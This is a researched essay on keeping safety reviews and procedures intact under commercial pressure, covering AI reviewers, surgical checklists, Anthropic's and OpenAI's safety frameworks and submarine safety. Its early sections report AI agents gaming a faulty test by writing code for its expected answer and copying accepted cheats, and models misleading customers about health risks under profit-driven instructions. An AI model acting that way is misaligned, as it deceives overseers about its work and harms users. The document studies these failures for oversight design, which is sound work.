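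Choosing a different kind of reviewer may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how general language models and specialised judging models scored work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even when allowed more reasoning effort. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The study measured errors against human ratings, and the raters disagreed on some items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

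### A rejected cheat can still spread

In an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an AI reviewer was very good at catching a clear violation, but many of the agents that saw the rejected work still broke the same rule.

Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade the agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

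Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In their written reasoning, the agents often gave the acceptance as a reason to copy. Vaid then replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always labelled as rejected.

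The reviewer recognised this kind of cheat even though it was the same model as the agents, GPT-5.6 Luna. The rule was explicit, and the violation was visible in the code. Correlated errors are probably a bigger problem when the author makes an honest mistake that the reviewer would also make.

The cheats probably spread because an "accepted" label signals that the system tolerates cheating and because the code shows a method that passes the test. Rejecting a cheat removes the signal but leaves the method visible. Vaid suggests that future research test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

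The timing of an objection also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team chat about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already listed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Withdrawing an approval may therefore undo only part of its effect. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, although here one example was enough.

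Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in real companies. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

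### Checkers with commercial instructions

An AI reviewer can face commercial pressure even without a salary to protect, because the people who write its instructions may want the release to go ahead. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, tested how eight models behaved when commercial instructions conflicted with users' safety. They wrote 32 scenarios about health products, investments, contracts, travel and shopping. In each one, the products with the highest profit margins could do customers the most harm. They ran every scenario at five levels of pressure, from neutral instructions to an order to treat revenue as the only measure of success and leave out warnings that might put buyers off.

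Another model played the customer, and a third scored each conversation from 1 (protected the user) to 10 (fully complied with the harmful instructions). At the neutral level, the average score was 1.08. At the highest level, six of the eight models scored 7 or more in 17% to 41% of cases. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did so in 2% and 0% of cases. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged the customer from seeing a doctor.

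None of the models became significantly more cautious as the possible harm grew, and five became significantly less cautious. Claude Opus 4.5 was both a subject and the judge, which could have biased the ratings in its favour, but human scorers largely agreed with its ratings, and two other judging models gave Claude models a similar advantage.

The conversations were simulated and in English, and companies have since released newer models. Few real businesses would write instructions as blunt as the most extreme ones in the study. More importantly, Petrova and Burden tested sales assistants rather than reviewers, and a model that misleads a customer when told to close a sale might still reject unsafe code. Still, their results give a company good reason to test its reviewing model under the instructions it will receive in use, including any about avoiding delays. They also suggest that it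 is risky to let the product team write those instructions or choose the model, because the team could then weaken the review without removing it from the release procedure.

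## When is the procedure itself at fault?

Breaking a procedure is sometimes the right thing to do. A nurse who skips a form to reach a patient who has stopped breathing acts well, as does an engineer who drops a test that can no longer detect anything. Neither is strictly bypassing the procedure, but an auditor would find the same missing signature or gap in the log as after a real bypass. An organisation that punishes every such gap will discipline some good staff for sound decisions and leave some bad rules in place.

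### Work as written and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work as written in the manual from work as done in practice. The two differ even when nobody is in a hurry, because the people who write a procedure cannot foresee every situation. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) summarises several decades of research on this gap. In one study, Julian Orr found that photocopier technicians diagnosed difficult faults by improvising and by telling each other "war stories" about past repairs, which preserved cases missing from the official documentation. If a manager had made the technicians stick to the manual, they would probably have fixed fewer photocopiers.

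*Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes the bind this puts workers in. They can follow a procedure when they should have adapted it, or adapt it and get it wrong. After an accident, an investigator can fault them for either.

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and finds two opposing views. On one view, rules are fixed limits that experts impose on fallible workers, and managers should suppress violations. On the other, rules are resources that skilled workers develop and adapt, and knowing how to do this is much of a worker's competence.

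Both views fit parts of an AI release. In the invented release, step 5, the outside approval, is meant to restrain people who want to go ahead, so it would be useless if those people could change it. Step 3, in which specialists attack the safeguards, would be much less effective on a new model if the specialists had to repeat last year's attacks.

### Rules that nobody can follow in full

In some industrial disputes, staff "work to rule", following every rule to the letter to slow or halt production. The tactic can only work if the organisation normally relies on them to do something other than follow the rules exactly. Teachers in England and Wales took similar action in 2012 and 2013, according to Perkbox's *Getting to grips with work-to-rule action*. Their unions advised them not to answer emails outside working hours, cover for absent colleagues or run extracurricular activities. The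 dispute is better evidence that schools depend on unwritten work than that their rules were impossible to follow.

Staff cannot follow some rules in the time they have. The senior engineer in the earlier example had to review 60 AI-assisted changes a day and spend 15 minutes on each. An eight-hour day allows 32 such reviews, so an engineer who followed the rule would fall 28 changes behind each day and 140 behind by the end of the week. To keep up, the engineer would have to cut each review to eight minutes. Managers who require both 15-minute reviews and 60 changes a day ensure that somebody will break one of the requirements.

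When staff say that a rule is unworkable, they may only mean that it is unworkable with the time and people they have. That doesn't make it a bad rule. The company could hire more reviewers or make fewer changes, and either might be wiser than shortening the reviews.

### The surgical checklist

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on the difference between adopting a rule and using it. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. Surgical teams paused before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating theatre. At each pause they confirmed points aloud, such as the patient's identity, allergies and the number of sponges used.

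The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. This may be partly because staff gave antibiotics correctly to 83% of patients who needed them, up from 56%. Three hospitals had moved this step from the ward to the operating theatre.

Staff still completed all six tracked safety steps for only 57% of patients, up from 34%. One hospital was already completing all six for 94% of its patients and continued at that rate, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new pauses and team introductions may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how consistently teams carried them out. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect).

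Many health systems then adopted the checklist quickly. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals during three months before each adopted its checklist and three months afterwards, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The risk of death, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have helped a little, but it did not come close to halving deaths.

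One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without really using it. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape found that figure hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The ministry had not required any team training, and Urbach himself suggested that imposing a checklist might not change a hospital's culture as much as letting staff develop their own, according to HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*. But 97 of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or made some other special effort to introduce the checklist, and early adopters, presumably the keenest, did no better than late ones.

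The other explanation is that the checklist was never as effective as it first seemed. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, complained that few of their critics had considered this. Many items on the list were already standard practice in Ontario, which left less room for improvement. They also argued that before-and-after studies can exaggerate benefits. At one Dutch hospital, for example, deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist, but staff tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

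Later evidence favours the checklist, with some reservations. A trial at two Norwegian hospitals introduced it to one group after another, in random order. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015) reports that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. *Impact of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (2019), a later account by the trial's own researchers, Haugen, Sevdalis and Søfteland, gives the second figure as 12.4%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

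Fourteen South Carolina hospitals completed a voluntary surgical checklist programme. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's other 44 hospitals rose from 3.5% to 3.71% (Harvard Gazette, *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*). The hospitals that volunteered and finished may also have been improving in other ways. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three analyses that pooled earlier studies. All three found roughly a quarter fewer deaths with the checklist, but most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated confidence in the results "critically low". The checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it properly, but its effect on deaths is less certain.

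It is hard to tell from teams' records whether they use the checklist properly. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared staff records with videos of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre. Staff had recorded 89% of the checklist items as complete, but the videos showed them completing only 47%. The study counted an item only if somebody addressed it aloud at the right time, so staff may have checked some of the others silently. However, the pause before the first incision covered eight items and typically lasted only about 40 seconds. Compliance can also fall after the checklist is introduced. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* found that it peaked at 60% during the introduction and later fell to 29.4%. It was lower at night and in emergencies, when a check may be most useful.

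### Outdated tests and forgotten reasons

An AI test can go out of date much faster than a surgical checklist. Suppose a developer gives every new model a three-day test of 100 hacking problems and treats a score of 60 as high risk. When the company wrote the test, the best model solved 20 problems. The new model solves all 100, and its successors will too. The test can still show that a model is above the threshold, but not how far above, so it cannot help anyone decide which safeguards are strong enough.

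A test can also become misleading. A test that asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions may reveal little about an agent that can carry out the instructions itself, and a good result might reassure people who ought to be worried. In both cases the company should replace the test. Replacing it takes weeks, so a company facing a deadline is likely to drop the old test, which takes a minute, and postpone the new one.

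Other steps stay in a procedure after everybody has forgotten what they are for. *Rules and Procedures* (Provan and Rae, 2019), a guide for safety professionals, has a section on avoiding "safety clutter", which means activities carried out in the name of safety that don't make work safer. Li and Zhao suggest that clutter might build up in organisations that use AI when they respond to an incident by adding a prohibition or another approval, but don't record which circumstance caused the failure. A few years later, staff would see an extra approval box and no reason for it.

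The box may still be useful. It might prevent a rare accident that only a former employee remembers, and a long period without accidents could mean that it works. The company should look for the incident that prompted the step before removing it. If it can't find one, it could suspend the step for minor changes and watch what happens.

Li and Zhao mainly argue that written procedures usually omit the cases in which people should not apply them. An organisation gives its AI system only the written procedure, while its experienced staff have also learned the exceptions. Suppose a company tells its AI customer-service agent to acknowledge an upset customer's feelings before discussing a solution. One customer keeps asking how much the refund will be, and the agent keeps sympathising, which makes the customer angrier. An experienced employee would have made an exception and given the figure.

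Li and Zhao propose recording three things for each rule: when it applies, a real case in which it failed, and the fact that distinguishes that case from those where the rule applies. In the example, that fact is whether the customer wants sympathy or a number. An agent that can't tell which the customer wants should pass the conversation to a person. This instruction is clearer than "send complex cases to a human" because the person knows what to decide.

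Their paper describes a concept and some ways to test it, but includes no data from real organisations. They recognise that the method depends on honest reports of failure. If 300 cases in a row reveal no new kind of exception, the chance that the next case reveals one is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). This estimate holds only if the cases are independent, conditions stay the same and staff report what goes wrong. Staff may stop reporting if the records name them and could count against them.

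A list of exceptions also gives managers under commercial pressure more ways to argue that a rule does not apply. OpenAI argued for an exception of this kind in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Telling a bad rule from an inconvenient one

People under pressure also call sound rules unworkable, and they often believe it. *Bending the rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) found that people are more likely to break procedures if they expect to have to bend the rules to get the work done, feel skilled enough to manage without them, notice shortcuts, or have planned the work badly. The expectation may come from a bad rule, but feeling skilled or seeing a chance to save time is not evidence that the rule is wrong.

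The Government of Alberta's *When good workers ignore the rules* cites research which found deliberate departures from procedure in nearly half of day-to-day operations, even in the most reliable organisations. Most of the workers involved cared about safety, and the cause was often a problem with the procedure, the training or the pressure they were under. However, workers who departed deliberately were also two to three times more likely to make unintended errors. Difficult conditions might cause both the departures and the errors, but the finding still gives some reason to doubt that people who break rules are mostly experts who know better.

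Three questions help distinguish a bad rule from an inconvenient one. Did the people who bypassed the rule report doing so? Do people who understand the work but have no stake in the deadline agree that the rule was wrong? Did the organisation then change the rule openly?

Unreported departures from a procedure hide the information needed to fix it. Some of the 28 items on the Copenhagen checklist may well be unnecessary, but the hospital could not use its records to find out which, because staff had recorded most of the skipped items as complete. In Vaid's experiment with AI agents, the procedure was at fault because one of the tests was wrong. Agents that reported the faulty test gave somebody a chance to fix it, while those that wrote code to pass it left it in place for the next agent.

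A departure from procedure can be a bad decision even when it is reported, as NASA's formal waivers for the shuttle's seals were. People with no stake in the deadline should therefore judge reported departures, though they can be wrong too, especially if they don't know the system. A company could ask testers from another product team, who know the work but gain nothing from the launch.

Openly changing a rule tests whether people believe their own objection to it, because the new rule will also cover models with no launch date. xAI's argument about coding models would have been more convincing if the company had written it into the rule as an exemption beforehand. In a companion paper, Hale and Borys make this kind of revision central to managing rules. They want the people who follow a rule to discuss it regularly with their supervisors, and through them with technical, safety and legal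 experts. They offered this as a framework for others to test.

The questions are harder to apply in an emergency. The nurse with the dying patient can't consult anyone and can only report the skipped form afterwards. If the circumstances were unusual, the hospital may have no reason to change the rule, and a waiver would better suit similar cases that staff can foresee.

Publishing a new rule does not make it an improvement either if the only people who think the old one was wrong are those who want the release. A developer can still sincerely conclude that a burdensome safety commitment no longer makes sense, and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has argued against making such commitments too rigid.

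## Why do AI companies rewrite commitments that begin to cost them?

A company that writes its own safety rules can usually rewrite them. Changing a rule damages trust and causes internal argument, so the company will tend to keep the rule for as long as following it is less expensive than dealing with those consequences. Suppose changing a rule would cost a developer $100 million. It will keep a rule that requires $20 million of safeguards, but it will be tempted to change one that would stop it training new models for a year, at a cost of $2 billion. Similarly, in 2025 Anthropic built the safeguards that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, called for, and in 2026 it dropped the part that might have required it to stop training new models.

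### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a framework of this kind. In a post announcing the latest rewrite, Anthropic (2026) describes the original structure as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

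The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the required safeguards. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still used similar language, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

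Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an exception for the conduct of rivals, and that exception grew. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but the exception now covered ordinary carelessness by a competitor, which is much more likely than an emergency.

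Anthropic also changed smaller requirements. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in 2024 it completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal, and extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from a few employees stealing a model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before activating ASL-3 that month.

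### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the promise to pause. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state, for example, moved from the company's own requirements to its recommendations for the industry.

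Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires it to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. These include filters on users' prompts and the model's answers, checks on trusted customers exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and controls against theft of the model. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, still oversees the policy, and staff can still report breaches anonymously.

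Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish two new kinds of document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that danger. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for reducing risk. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress, and it has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished building an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic chose this goal itself and was moderately confident of reaching it, so meeting it is weaker evidence than meeting a target set by somebody else.

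Anthropic kept some conditional promises to delay. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will also delay if necessary to match them. Both promises depend on facts about other companies that Anthropic may not be able to establish.

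The timing of the rewrite looks bad in one respect. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a higher one. However, Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he began pushing for it in February 2025.

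### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023. He accepts much of the responsibility for the change and admits that Anthropic had let people think it was binding itself. In his view, these policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards sooner, to test practices that governments might later require, and to spread agreement about the risks. He says a unilateral pause was never a core aim.

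Karnofsky thinks the old policy partly achieved the first of these aims. His best example is resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. To meet the ASL-3 standard, researchers prioritized new filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Engineers then had to build the filters into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and he believes they cooperated because the company had publicly declared the goal. He is less sure that jailbreak resistance deserved so much effort. He is also ambivalent about security, where the policy increased the company's capacity but may have drawn attention away from dull, general improvements.

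Staff generally understood the higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without halting or nearly halting AI development, perhaps for years. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND which found that the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, the impossible target did not make people work harder. They could either try approaches that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

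It also put pressure on the people assessing the models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Because he works there, his defence of its decisions deserves less weight than his admission of pressure, which reflects badly on the company.

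Karnofsky argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to write good rigid rules for it. A company may commit itself to a burdensome measure that turns out to do little for safety. Its staff may then follow the wording but ignore the purpose, and come to resent safety work as a whole. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, with milder consequences for missing them, such as public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews. He concedes that these consequences may be a weaker incentive.

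Karnofsky thinks it was better to rewrite the promise than to keep it and invoke the exception if necessary, because invoking the exception would have taught other developers that they can scrap a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He also doubts that it would have alarmed anybody, since developers often reach a point where they can no longer show that the risk from AI is low but cannot show that it is high either. More than nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, and despite a large randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. A company that stopped work on such inconclusive evidence might look deluded, while its rivals found it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

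### Is it a coordination problem?

Anthropic's official reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of this situation, which it says has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

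Karnofsky supports the new policy but doubts that this is a true coordination problem, in which every company would prefer all of them to slow down and each goes fast only because it cannot trust the rest. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

The difference matters for the conditional promises. If Anthropic's description is right, promising to be careful when others are careful could help everyone slow down. If Karnofsky is right, at least one competitor will never meet the condition, so the promises will rarely apply. He describes the promises as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thinks a real solution would need another mechanism.

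### People who relied on the promise

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that had influenced other people's decisions. Some people supported the company or joined it because they believed it would stop if it could not meet its own conditions. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

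Habryka is recalling private conversations, but there is also public evidence. When somebody complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, quoted the sentence about pausing and called the complaint "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. The policy always allowed for revision. However, if senior staff dismiss people who doubt a commitment, those people can fairly object when the company drops it.

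Few of the critics Mowshowitz quotes want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants the company held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the rule later. He mainly concludes that people should now treat the company's commitments as no more than statements of intent.

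As far as the public record shows, Anthropic's promise to pause never stopped it from training or releasing anything, and Anthropic removed the promise before it could do so. Some critics go further and argue that a rule that a company drops when it would have to change its plans was never a constraint. That describes the promise reasonably well, but it is too strong for the policy as a whole, because ASL-3 did make Anthropic do costly work that Karnofsky believes it would not otherwise have done.

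Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had mixed views. Their first reaction was negative, and they still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a commitment the company would not have kept. They particularly value the Risk Reports' coverage of internal models.

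They also suggest measures Anthropic could have added without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. Their most serious complaint about the new documents is that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the reduction and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

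These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The last condition is also weak because the minimum level of protection it requires can fall. Suppose two careful developers each have safeguards rated 10 on some scale, and a careless third releases a similar model with safeguards rated 4. Both careful developers could lower theirs to 5 and still be more protective than the third.

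OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. A recommendation to delay binds the product teams, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can accept risks that the group advised against. The board can reverse that decision.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) coded each provision of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, they found that the framework requests evaluation of only a small minority of AI risks, encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

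Reading a safety framework this way is useful because firm wording can hide a permissive rule. But it shows only what the framework allows, and a company may be more cautious than that. OpenAI's leaders cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 even though, on this reading, the framework would have let them release it. A permissive framework leaves such decisions to whoever is in charge at the time.

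### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic has since made the kind of finding that Karnofsky said the old policy discouraged. The remaining threshold for automated research concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

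Karnofsky says that crossing a threshold at this level would once have required a pause or slowdown. It now requires security research, detailed logs of AI development, tests of the models' behaviour and, for heavily redacted Risk Reports, an outside review. Anthropic made the finding before it had to on the basis of its current models, which fits his prediction that a company will be more candid when the consequences are milder. This is only one case, though, and Anthropic had revised the definition of the threshold twice since February.

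The pressure may not have disappeared either. Anthropic's August Risk Report estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from its figures and thought the public version understated the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. With an estimate this close to the threshold, people could disagree honestly, but a small bias could also decide the answer.

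Outsiders cannot easily check why a company rewrote a commitment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause does not cover all development. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that developers should slow down and proposed laws to control the pace.

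Anthropic paused releases nine months after it stopped promising to do so. This counts against the view that dropping the promise showed it would never put safety ahead of sales. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but this pause began at the end of November and is too recent to judge by that test. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December. Unless one of the conditional promises applies, that version does not require the pause, and the managers who started it can end it.

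### The incentive not to find danger

A large penalty for finding danger gives a company a reason to test less thoroughly. Suppose a developer must pause, at a cost of $2 billion, if its tests show that a model is dangerous. It thinks a thorough test has a 10% chance of showing this and a quick one a 3% chance. The expected cost of a pause is then $200 million with the thorough test and $60 million with the quick one. Even if both tests cost the same to run, the company can expect to save $140 million by choosing the quick one, on top of whatever it gains by releasing the model sooner.

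Removing the penalty removes that temptation, but it also lets a company release a model it has found to be dangerous. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic may conclude that the risk is high and still argue that the benefits justify it. If that argument relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create, Anthropic's board and an outside trust must approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and also decide what the company does next. Separation of duties is supposed to prevent the same people from doing both.

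A company could have one group rate the model and record its rating, and a different group then decide how to respond, without the power to edit the rating. The raters' pay should depend on whether later evidence supports their ratings, not on whether the model is released.

Smaller consequences would also help. If the tests in the example triggered $20 million of extra safeguards instead of a $2 billion pause, choosing the quick test would save an expected $1.4 million rather than $140 million. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements may be sensible. A series of modest steps would also give managers less reason to rewrite the rules all at once.

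Some safeguards do not depend on a finding of danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Staff still had to compare the models, but they no longer had to decide whether a new one had crossed a disputed threshold before starting the report.

A company can also require safeguards unless its tests rule the danger out, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3. A quick test can rarely do that, so managers who want to avoid the safeguards have a reason to pay for a thorough one. But the safeguards will sometimes apply to harmless models. If the safeguards are expensive, managers will again want to change the rule, and whether they can depends on who else has to agree.

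## Which industries have kept separate approval intact, and how?

The US Navy's submarine programme, the drug industry and American nuclear power plants have all kept a separate check on their work for more than forty years. Each has had at least one serious lapse, usually because somebody controlled the evidence the checkers relied on. Only the drug makers competed hard for customers throughout that period.

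### Submarines

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A brazed pipe joint probably failed, flooding the engine room with saltwater that shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. When the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, ice blocked the pipes.

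Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. About 14% of the tested joints were substandard. If the rest were no better, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a deliberately narrow programme for keeping seawater out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. NASA's study of the Navy's methods, the *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), describes "boundary books" that list the components that could play a part in flooding. The narrow scope makes strict rules practical, because the Navy doesn't have to apply them to every pipe on board.

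The Navy divides responsibility among three offices at Naval Sea Systems Command, its engineering headquarters. A programme manager answers for the cost, schedule and quality of the submarines. A technical authority sets the standards, and a safety and quality assurance office audits the work and enforces compliance. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a book on system safety, explains that programme managers can choose only among designs that the technical authority has accepted. A manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the technical authority to assess the risk and sign a waiver. At NASA, by contrast, the managers themselves waived the constraint on the shuttle's seals.

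Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying officer, with representatives of the other two offices attending. According to Sullivan, any of them can stop the process until a problem is resolved. People who aren't responsible for meeting the delivery date therefore have the authority to stop the process.

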